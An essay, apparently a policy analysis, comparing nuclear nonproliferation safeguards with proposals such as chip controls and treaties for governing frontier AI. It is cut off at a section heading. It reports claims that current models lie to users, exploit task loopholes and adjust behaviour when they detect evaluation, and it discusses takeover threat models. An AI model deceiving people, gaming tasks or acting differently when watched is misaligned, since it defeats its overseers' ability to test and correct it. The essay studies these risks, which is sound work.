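# Nuclear nonproliferation as a template for governing frontier AI

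## How nuclear nonproliferation works

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. It rests on a 1968 treaty, inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and export rules agreed among supplier countries, which together are usually called a regime. Since 2023, some people who build or study artificial intelligence have proposed something similar for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In May of that year, the founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for work on superintelligence. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, quoted the line in the magazine *Asterisk* (2023) and warned that such comparisons can fail quickly. Whether they do depends on technical details such as what an inspector counts and how large the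 error in that count is.

### Why the material matters most

In a nuclear bomb, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons that split more atoms. Few materials can sustain this chain reaction fast enough for an explosion. The two that matter in practice are highly enriched uranium (HEU) and plutonium, known together as fissile material.

Natural uranium is unsuitable for a bomb because only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. Both are the same element, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them. Enrichment plants use the small difference in mass between the atoms, typically by spinning uranium gas through long series of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) puts the lower limit of highly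 enriched uranium (HEU) at 20 per cent. The same machinery can enrich uranium past that limit, which is a large part of what makes nonproliferation difficult. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, observes that operators can convert many kinds of enrichment plant rather easily from making reactor fuel to making HEU.

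Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors make it when uranium-238 atoms in the fuel capture neutrons and then decay, in two steps, into plutonium-239. To extract it, workers chop up the spent fuel, dissolve it in nitric acid and separate the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. Spent fuel is intensely radioactive, so they do all of this by remote handling behind thick shielding. A bomb needs little plutonium. The first nuclear explosion, in July 1945, used 6 kilograms (von Hippel and Takubo, *Banning Plutonium Separation*, 2022). A 30-megawatt reactor, which is large for a research reactor but tiny compared with a power station, can make about 8 kilograms in a year if it runs three-quarters of the time.

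The knowledge needed to build a weapon became public early, so Robichaud's *Asterisk* essay treats the two materials, plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), as the limiting factor. The IAEA estimates that a state holding either one as metal could turn it into finished bomb components in 7 to 10 days. Starting from spent fuel would take one to three months, and starting from uranium enriched below 20 per cent would take three to twelve. These estimates are deliberately cautious. They assume that the state has already built the necessary workshops and tested the weapon's other parts, so they are a poor guide to how long a beginner would take. They do show that outsiders would have very little time to react once a state has the material, which is why the regime concentrates on it.

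Enrichment and reprocessing are also easier to control than weapon designs, because they happen in industrial plants that inspectors can find and visit, whereas a design is information. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study that compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, Vermeer (2024) concludes that physical assets are much easier to govern than non-physical ones, and that effective regimes tend to concentrate on the physical ones.

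### The bargain of 1968

The Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed. By the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were both worried enough about the further spread of nuclear weapons to negotiate a treaty together. States signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in July 1968, and it took effect in 1970. The treaty has eleven articles, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) publishes in full as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

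The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Under Article I, these five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states build them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to acquire them. Article III requires the states without weapons to accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It also bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make fissile material, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises wide exchange of technology.

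The treaty has in effect let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons, although Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, but any of them may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

France and China stayed out of the treaty at first, as did India, Israel, Pakistan and several other states with weapons programmes. By the time of Robichaud's *Asterisk* essay, it had 191 members, nearly every country. Robichaud also points out that the right to peaceful use under Article IV can include a country's own enrichment and reprocessing plants, so a state may come very close to a bomb without breaking any rule. Because the treaty permits most of the steps toward a weapon, the regime needs someone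 to monitor them.

### Safeguards, step by step

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It does this through accounting and inspection, known as safeguards, and much of the work resembles a warehouse audit.

A state first declares to the International Atomic Energy Agency what nuclear material it has and where. It also supplies the design of each facility, including the layout, the flow of material, and the points where the operator will measure it. Inspectors check the design against the actual building, since material could be removed through a pipe that the drawings leave out. The facility then forms one or more "material balance areas", zones for which the operator keeps a ledger of all nuclear material that enters and leaves.

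Next comes measurement. Where the material consists of separate objects, such as sealed fuel assemblies, staff can count them, and the ledger should match the count exactly. A plant that handles powder, gas or liquid is a different matter. There the operator has to weigh, sample and analyse, and each of these steps carries an error. At intervals the operator measures everything on hand and closes the books with a simple equation:

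MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". The IAEA expects it to differ from zero in a plant that handles loose material, partly because of measurement error and partly because some material clings to pipes and filters. Theft could also cause a non-zero MUF, but the cause is usually one of these.

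Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between measurements. Once an inspector has measured a container and attached a tamper-evident seal, nobody needs to measure it again while the seal is intact. Cameras serve the same purpose for storage areas and fuel being moved.

Inspectors then visit the plant, where they compare its records with the state's reports, count items, take their own measurements and send samples to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria. Some visits come at a moment's notice, according to the IAEA Bulletin (2022). Inspectors look for the kinds of concealment the IAEA lists, including false records, dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones, and material borrowed from another site for the duration of the inspection. At Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant, an inspector was present on each of three daily shifts whenever the plant ran, according to Ehinger and Johnson's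 *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (2009).

Finally, the agency reports its conclusions about each state, and the wording depends on the state's safeguards agreement. Only the states that promised to forgo the bomb accept inspection of all their nuclear material. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that in the five nuclear-weapon states, the agency vouched that year only for material in "selected facilities", since those states submit to safeguards voluntarily and choose what to offer. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, it vouched only for the particular items under safeguards.

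If a state refuses access, the IAEA cannot force its way in, but it can take the matter to the UN Security Council, which can issue binding demands. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that even where everyone cooperates, inspectors can never finally prove compliance, though they may prove a violation beyond doubt.

### How much, and how soon

The IAEA plans inspections using the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it considers that a bomb could be made. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU). For uranium containing less than 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, about the amount in 10 tonnes of natural uranium. These quantities allow for losses in manufacture, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the minimum amounts needed to sustain a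 chain reaction.

The other half of the goal is timely detection, which means noticing a diversion before the state can turn the material into a weapon. The conversion times above therefore determine how often inspectors check. Material that is days or weeks from a bomb needs frequent checks, while natural uranium can be checked less often. At Tokai, which separates plutonium, the agency added a monthly check of the stock to the main inventory.

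All of these numbers are conventions. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* traces the detection goals to an advisory group that proposed them in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines, expressly not as requirements. They are still in use almost half a century later. A threshold in kilograms does not go out of date by itself, because a kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1977.

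### A plant that separates eight tonnes a year

The limits of the accounting are clearest at a large reprocessing plant. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can account for it to within 1 per cent, its records are uncertain by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities (enough for ten bombs), even when the plant is in perfect order.

Both inputs are plausible. The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Published estimates of its annual plutonium output range from 7 tonnes, in the Nippon.com article *Japan Moves to Reduce Plutonium Reserves Amid International Concern*, to about 9, from the anti-nuclear group WISE International. Eight tonnes is in the middle and fits the 1 per cent yield at the smaller German plant at Karlsruhe, which, according to Ehinger and Johnson, recovered around 300 kilograms of plutonium from around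 30 tonnes of fuel. The 1 per cent uncertainty is the IAEA's expected value for closing the balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant. That value is based on operating experience in the 1970s, and a modern plant may well do better.

The 1 per cent is a standard deviation, however, so an honest operator's books at such a plant would be off by more than 80 kilograms in about one year out of three. An inspector who raised the alarm at that level would often accuse innocent operators. If the agency will accept a false alarm in only 5 per cent of cases, and the errors follow the usual bell curve, it has to set the alarm at about 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kilograms. It can then catch a real diversion 95 times in 100 only if the diverted amount is at least another 1.65 standard deviations above the alarm level. The total is 3.3 standard deviations, the factor that the Office of Technology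 Assessment uses, which is 264 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. To detect the loss of a single significant quantity with the same confidence, the plant would have to close its annual balance to within about 0.03 per cent.

Shorter accounting periods help. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator and the agency calculate the balance weekly or even daily. If the plant works fifty weeks a year, 160 kilograms pass through in a week, and 1 per cent of that is 1.6 kilograms. But the operator and the agency must also measure the plutonium in tanks and pipes at the time of each balance, which could approach 600 kilograms at the British plant THORP. Errors that are always in the same direction accumulate from week to week, and a patient thief can take less at a time. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that conventional accounting could not reliably detect the loss of one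 bomb's worth a year from a plant handling much more than 100 tonnes of fuel, and it was not sure that the newer methods could.

The same study also rightly objected to judging safeguards by material accounting alone. Anyone who wants to steal plutonium has to carry it out through walls, past cameras and radiation monitors, and accounting error doesn't help them do that. The IAEA relied heavily on this second line of defence at Rokkasho. Ehinger and Johnson describe how its staff identified nearly 100 of the plant's hundreds of tanks as important for safeguards, took part in calibrating them, and recorded the pipework with a laser scanner so that later visitors could spot any change. The staff also found a design fault in the tank where the plant makes its first accurate measurement. Air collecting under metal sheaths was distorting the pressure readings, and the operator had to cut the sheaths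 away at great cost. None of this yields a number comparable to the 80 kilograms, so it is hard to say how much confidence it adds. It also hasn't been tested in full operation, since the plant was still unfinished in September 2026 after repeated postponements, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a reprint from the *Japan Times*.

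### The suppliers organise

Safeguards deal with material that a country already has, but exporters decide whether it can get the plants and equipment in the first place. In 1974 India exploded a device that it described as peaceful, which showed how little exporters had been asking of their customers. The plutonium came from a nominally civilian programme, and India had separated it with help from Atoms for Peace, the American scheme for sharing nuclear technology. India had broken no NPT promise, because it had never joined the treaty. As von Hippel and Takubo recount, observers then found Brazil, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan heading down the same path.

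Seven major suppliers first met in London in 1975 to tighten the rules on nuclear exports (Reitmann, 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). Their group, later named the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 participating governments. They agree on common guidelines for exporting nuclear material, equipment and technology, as well as "dual-use" items, which have ordinary industrial uses but would also help a weapons programme. A related "trigger list" from 1974 names the items whose export requires IAEA safeguards. The list filled a gap in Article III, which mentions specially designed equipment without defining it.

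The guidelines are voluntary, and each government has to write them into its own law. They mainly stop suppliers from competing by offering looser controls. Reitmann describes them as a common standard among countries that compete for the same market. Without such a standard, a strict exporter loses the order to a lenient one. A suppliers' group could also include France, a major supplier that was still outside the NPT. Export controls made a weapons programme slower, more expensive and riskier to attempt, but they did not stop everyone. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer often called the father of Pakistan's bomb, built an illicit network in spite of them.

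### Iraq and the undeclared site

The worst failure of safeguards was in Iraq, where the nuclear accounts were in reasonable order. Iraq was a member of the NPT, and the IAEA inspected its declared nuclear sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme alongside its open nuclear programme, partly close to sites that inspectors visited. Iraq had even used an inspected research reactor to irradiate undeclared uranium, from which it separated about 3 grams of plutonium, a trivial amount. The main weapons programme was in facilities that Iraq had not declared. In 1992, the IAEA found that North Korea was hiding part of its past plutonium production.

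Better measurement would not have helped much in Iraq. Member states had in effect asked the IAEA to confirm that declarations were correct, but the more important question was whether they were complete. The agency already had the right to request "special inspections" at undeclared sites, but it needed a reason to suspect a site and the state's permission to enter. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that finding undeclared facilities probably mattered more than further refining safeguards at declared ones. It added that the IAEA is not an intelligence service and would depend on member states to tell it where to look.

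In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, which led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol gives the agency much more information, including details of its trade in certain equipment and of nuclear-related work that involves no nuclear material. It also gives inspectors wider access at short notice. When both the ordinary agreement and the protocol are in force, the agency can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that *all* nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999. The protocol is optional, though. In a 2023 *Asterisk* essay, Robichaud counted 140 states that had accepted it, which left roughly fifty NPT members under the older, weaker rules.

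Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. North Korea joined the treaty and then announced its withdrawal in 2003. Vermeer counts ten states that have ever built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which dismantled its six warheads.

### The AI terms

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Developers set the weights by training the model rather than by hand. They feed it enormous amounts of text and other data, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model's outputs come closer to what the developers want. To run the trained model, a computer uses the fixed weights to calculate an answer to a user's question. One answer takes very little computing compared with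 a training run, but a popular service answers millions of people all day, so running models can also occupy a great many machines.

Both activities need compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. The best-known maker of these chips is the American company Nvidia, and analysts often express the size of a data centre in H100-equivalents, units of performance equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed in operations per second. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform at most about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP over 100 days. Real runs perform fewer operations because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

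People who compare AI to nuclear technology are drawn to compute because it is the part of AI that most resembles a material. A model is made from data, algorithms and computing power, and *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Kamel, 2024) calls computing power the most tangible of the three for governance. Chips are made in factories, take up space and draw electricity. The finished weights, however, are a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models by publishing the file for anyone to download.

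## Why a possible AI successor invites nuclear-style controls

Governments let companies sell most dangerous technologies. They set standards for cars, drugs and aircraft, allow injured people to sue, and tighten the rules after accidents. Those who would treat AI more like plutonium usually fear that advanced AI could become an autonomous successor, one that pursues its own goals and could replace humans as the ones in control. They mostly expect this from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks.

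### From successor to input control

The argument from that fear to controls on chips has five steps:

1. An AI may come to pursue goals of its own and be capable enough to escape human control.
2. The harm it does will then not depend on who built it, or why.
3. One builder anywhere is therefore enough to endanger everyone.
4. Nobody can repair the damage afterwards, so lawsuits and product recalls come too late.
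5. Governments must therefore act before the system exists, on the inputs it requires, in every country.

The fullest recent version of this argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that most large risks from AI come from people using it as a tool, and they think humanity could probably survive those. They make an exception for an AI that could permanently disempower humanity, which they think current methods are prone to produce because nobody can adjust a model's weights by hand to install a chosen goal. Today's models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to prevent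 this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. A review in Lawfare calls this unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is (making an AI do what its developers intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. The case for a halt requires less certainty than the book expresses, though. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be enough to justify one.

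Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gives odds of that order or worse. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years, which he called "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). A few days later, he told an interviewer that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin 2026) reports that he changed his view partly because systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Those results are good evidence that capabilities are growing fast, but much weaker evidence about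 what goals such systems would have.

Nuclear weapons are tools, whereas superintelligent systems would be agents with objectives of their own, writes Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). A nuclear warhead does nothing until somebody decides to use it, so a French warhead is a different danger from the same warhead in the hands of a terrorist group. On this view, a well-meaning laboratory that cannot control its superintelligent system is as dangerous as a reckless one. MIRI's draft agreement turns this into a legal presumption that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing.

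But who builds the AI stops mattering only if nobody can solve alignment in time. Scher and colleagues say that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to solve it. If one laboratory could solve it and another could not, it would matter very much which of them built such an AI first. Much of the disagreement about what to do comes back to this point.

Simple arithmetic supports the claim that one builder is enough. If ten projects each run an independent 5 per cent risk of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. In practice the risks are unlikely to be independent. If alignment is easy for everyone or hard for everyone, the projects will tend to succeed or fail together, and in the extreme case ten are no more dangerous than one. Either way, keeping the number of builders small would not be good enough. The NPT gets credit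 for limiting the number of nuclear states, yet four countries beyond the original five have the bomb. Article I of the draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book likens a single superintelligence built by a non-member to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so by that standard a record like the NPT's would mean four catastrophes.

Liability and recalls work only if courts and regulators still function after an accident. Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems are in control and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Even before that point, a government might struggle to intervene. In a lecture covered by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said that an AI working against a government could recruit human allies and spread confusion,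 so that ordinary people could not tell whether the problem was the AI or a government abusing it.

This part of the argument is more convincing for a sudden loss of control than for a slow one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also describe a gradual version, in which companies and armies hand over one decision after another because their competitors are doing the same. People would have years to object, but Hendrycks et al. doubt that anyone would, since by then switching the systems off would cut off people's livelihoods.

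Scher and colleagues give two reasons for acting before a model is trained. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a limit has to leave a wide margin. And once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control running models as well as training them, which is far more intrusive. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, while advanced chips pass through a handful of companies. The draft therefore relies mainly on controlling hardware, by capping training and inspecting chips, though it also restricts some research. On the need to include every country, Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American halt alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

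### AI as a product

The more ordinary view is that AI does harm through the ways people use it, so remedies should target those uses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, defend this view in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that treats AI as "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet.

One of their examples is a program that the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a prediction would come too late to help. An inspector who counted the chips used to train the program would not have found this problem, but a regulator of medical software or a hospital running a careful trial might have. Finance offers a similar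 case. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too violently.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit several weaknesses in product regulation. It is often hard to prove that an AI caused a particular injury, and fear of lawsuits can discourage people from developing useful things. They would rather build resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. The European Union's AI Act also belongs to the product regulation tradition, since it borrows its risk management from product safety law, as Hatz (2025) points out in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

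Narayanan and Kapoor think AI accidents should be compared to accidents at nuclear power stations rather than to the bomb. A country with unsafe reactors mostly harms itself, so states never raced to build them the way they raced to build warheads. Chernobyl's fallout did cross borders, but the Soviet Union had nothing to gain from the accident. The comparison depends on whether a successor AI is possible, because the harm from a runaway superintelligence would not stay local.

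Narayanan and Kapoor reject that premise. They complain that utopians and pessimists alike treat AI as "akin to a separate species", whereas they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that researchers could find out whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed the same kind of risk. Early in 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is different, because measurement cannot settle in advance whether it will happen. They also think that probability estimates for AI catastrophe have no proper foundation, because there are no past cases to count and no accurate model to calculate from. That objection applies to both Christiano's coin flip and MIRI's 10 per cent.

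Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary caution to catch most problems early. For example, a robot that ignored traffic laws because it was told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would be sent back for repairs long before anyone gave it real authority. This argument is persuasive for clumsy systems, but less so for a system that can tell when someone is testing it. Gibbs quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can already do this and adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. A good record on small tasks is weaker evidence if the system knows it is being evaluated. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that AI itself can help to solve, and they may be right, but their expectation that caution will catch problems early depends on solving it.

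They also concede that if future AI is superintelligence, nonproliferation seems appealing and is "possibly even a necessary" measure. They still reject it, partly because they find superintelligence as usually described incoherent and partly because they think nobody could enforce the controls.

### The history of "an IAEA for AI"

Scholars were using the IAEA as a model for governing AI before ChatGPT existed. Hatz lists papers from 2019 and 2021. The idea reached a wide public in May 2023 through OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever signed.

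OpenAI proposed reserving nuclear-style oversight for superintelligence. An international authority would cover any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers were meeting safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find the projects. Companies could begin by adopting the requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. The authority would focus on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to national governments. OpenAI wanted AI below the threshold treated as an ordinary product, without licences or audits, because it considered the risks of models at the time comparable to those of other internet technologies.

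OpenAI did not propose to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It argued that the benefits were too great, that costs were falling and more groups were building it, and that a halt would need "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still not work. The best-known nuclear proposal for AI therefore follows the five steps only part of the way. Its signatories agreed that the danger might be existential and that governments could not simply react to it, but they assumed that a careful builder, under inspection, could make the system safe. IAEA inspectors at an enrichment plant work on a similar assumption. They treat the plant as legitimate and only check whether its operator is following the rules.

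Altman's public support for global oversight has varied since then. In 2025 he warned that too tight an approach could hold the United States back in the AI race, according to Daily Sabah's *AI regulation 'urgently' needed, OpenAI's Altman says*. He returned to the idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where he said he expected the world "may need something like the IAEA" for international coordination, able to respond quickly as circumstances change, according to Independent on Saturday's *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation* (2026). In 2023 the founders had called such a body "likely".

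The suggestion was unlikely to win support at the summit. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes an agenda that had shifted from safety to spreading and adopting AI, and a US government that opposed formal global structures but might tolerate voluntary cooperation. The comparison still appeals to people outside government. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, cite nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks the world has governed before. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. Miotti, writing in the same magazine six days later, wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence immediately rather than wait for another warning shot.

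### A ban for everyone, or a club of holders

If a system is dangerous merely because it exists, no state can safely have one, including the states that write the rules. The NPT's division of states into five that may have nuclear weapons and the rest that may not made sense because a bomb's danger depends on who holds it.

Most supporters of the successor argument want controls that bind every country. In his 2023 article *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, Yudkowsky demanded limits on training with "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries". Miotti writes that no country has an interest in any actor building superintelligence, "including itself". Scher and colleagues modelled the opening article of their draft agreement on the NPT's but made it much stronger. The NPT's opening article only bars the nuclear states from spreading the bomb. The draft would also bar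 every party from building superintelligence, and would require each to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to prevent its development in countries outside the agreement.

Scher and colleagues had to look outside the nuclear regime for a precedent, and they cite the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which dealt with a weapon before armies had adopted it. That protocol forbids only using and transferring such lasers, so a state could still test one. Their draft also forbids work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because a superintelligence might escape during a test, a developer might build one by accident, and nobody knows exactly where the point of no return is. The draft resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention more than the NPT, since that convention bans a whole class of weapons for all its members. It also borrows the convention's short-notice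 inspections and its procedure for settling disputes.

Some of the NPT's inequality would survive, even though nobody would hold the forbidden system. The United States and China would make up the initial executive council, each with a veto, and inspectors from both would have to approve the larger training runs. Countries outside the agreement could not own the relevant chips. The two states would therefore control how close everyone else could come to building the system.

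### The same controls without a successor

The threat of terrorism can justify many of the same measures without assuming anything about an AI's goals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from cases such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Its members had limited expertise, and an AI that could guide a similar group step by step through making a pathogen might allow it to cause far more harm.

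Hendrycks and colleagues propose to reliably track high-end AI chips and stop smugglers from supplying rogue actors, to protect model weights from theft, and to build safeguards against malicious use into AI services. They explicitly compare the chip controls with controls on fissile material. The argument works even if every AI remains an obedient tool, because an obedient tool is what a terrorist would want. It does assume that attackers gain more from the technology than defenders do. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is true of engineered pathogens and of attacks on infrastructure, where operators may leave software unpatched for years. Where defenders have the advantage, they say, the technology should spread widely.

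Not everyone who supports chip controls believes in AI takeover. Scher and colleagues expect some people to back a halt for other reasons, such as unemployment or misuse. The two arguments differ on how to treat the great powers. Keeping chips from terrorists is compatible with the United States and China both running the world's most powerful models, which is roughly what Hendrycks and colleagues expect. Their scheme fits the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states much better than MIRI's does.

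*Superintelligence Strategy* treats loss of control as a serious and separate threat. It describes a hypothetical AI that does research at 100 times human speed, in 10,000 copies, each helping to design the next generation, and it calls losing control of such a process at full speed "highly likely and the default". It proposes deterrence, in which each power threatens to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. The paper argues that a moratorium is unlikely to work, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger one, and without verification each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret.

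### Accepting the danger and building anyway

Others who accept that an AI might take over still prefer to build it, either to do so before someone worse does or to use early systems to solve the problem. Scher and colleagues place Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among those who would race ahead while slowing opponents down.

Racing to build a dangerous system can look reasonable. Suppose a cautious laboratory puts its own risk of losing control at 10 per cent and a careless rival's at 30 per cent. If one of them is bound to build the system, the world is safer if the cautious one does, provided it then prevents the rival from finishing. If both build it and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37 per cent, which is higher than if the careless rival built it alone. If governments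 could stop both, nobody would need to run either risk. People who agree on how dangerous the technology is can still disagree about racing because they disagree about whether governments can stop both laboratories.

Competition also changes how much risk people will accept. Before the first nuclear test, scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and that the test went ahead because calculations put the real figure lower. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a 10 per cent risk, which is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

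The other hope is to automate alignment research. This was the goal of a team that OpenAI has since disbanded, and it remains a main focus of a team at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to create. A misaligned assistant also may not work honestly on aligning its successors. They argue that nobody should be confident enough in the plan to stake so much on it, though they don't claim it must fail.

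Christiano doesn't fit neatly into either camp. He hopes that governments will slow AI development, but because he gives no current alignment method better than even odds, he also hopes that AI systems will work out how to align superintelligence during a period of very rapid progress. Although he thinks takeover is quite likely, his most urgent demand is for control of information, which is narrower than a ban. Constantin reports that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security can prevent theft, which might take six to 12 months. Otherwise, a company that later slowed down for safety could lose its lead to whoever had stolen its work.

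### Copying nuclear institutions and learning from them

For her review, Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works that study a nuclear case to draw lessons for AI, and found 43. They deal with four problems: the early years of a transformative technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

Some of these works use a nuclear institution as a template, most often the IAEA. Most of the analyses also list reasons why a copy would disappoint. The agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI develops faster than institutions do, and private companies lead the work. There has also been no event like Hiroshima to create agreement about the danger.

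Other works draw on nuclear history for concepts, warnings, or proof that statesmen once took radical proposals seriously (the failed Baruch Plan is the usual example). These uses don't require AI to closely resemble a bomb. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the secret Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope of a long secret lead late in development. Jeffrey Ding studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with rivals. He found that the more complex the technology, the more trust sharing it required, since each side risked giving away sensitive information. Hatz argues that critics who merely list differences between the two fields miss this value, because learning that a nuclear policy would *not* work for AI is also useful.

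She is right about that, although her method made the finding likely. She left out works that discuss the comparison without studying a nuclear case in any depth, and works that make no recommendations for AI, so she was unlikely to include people who think the comparison is pointless. Her defence also doesn't cover the last of the five steps. Anyone who says that governments can prevent superintelligence by controlling chips, as they slowed the spread of the bomb by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, is proposing to copy a method, and that requires a close resemblance.

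## Are AI chips comparable to fissile material?

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI chips are similar enough to fissile material that governments should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", an approach they call compute security. Sastry and colleagues (2024) make the most detailed argument that this is feasible, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that officials can detect large concentrations of chips, count the chips, deny people access to them, and trace them to a handful of suppliers.

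### Necessity and scarcity

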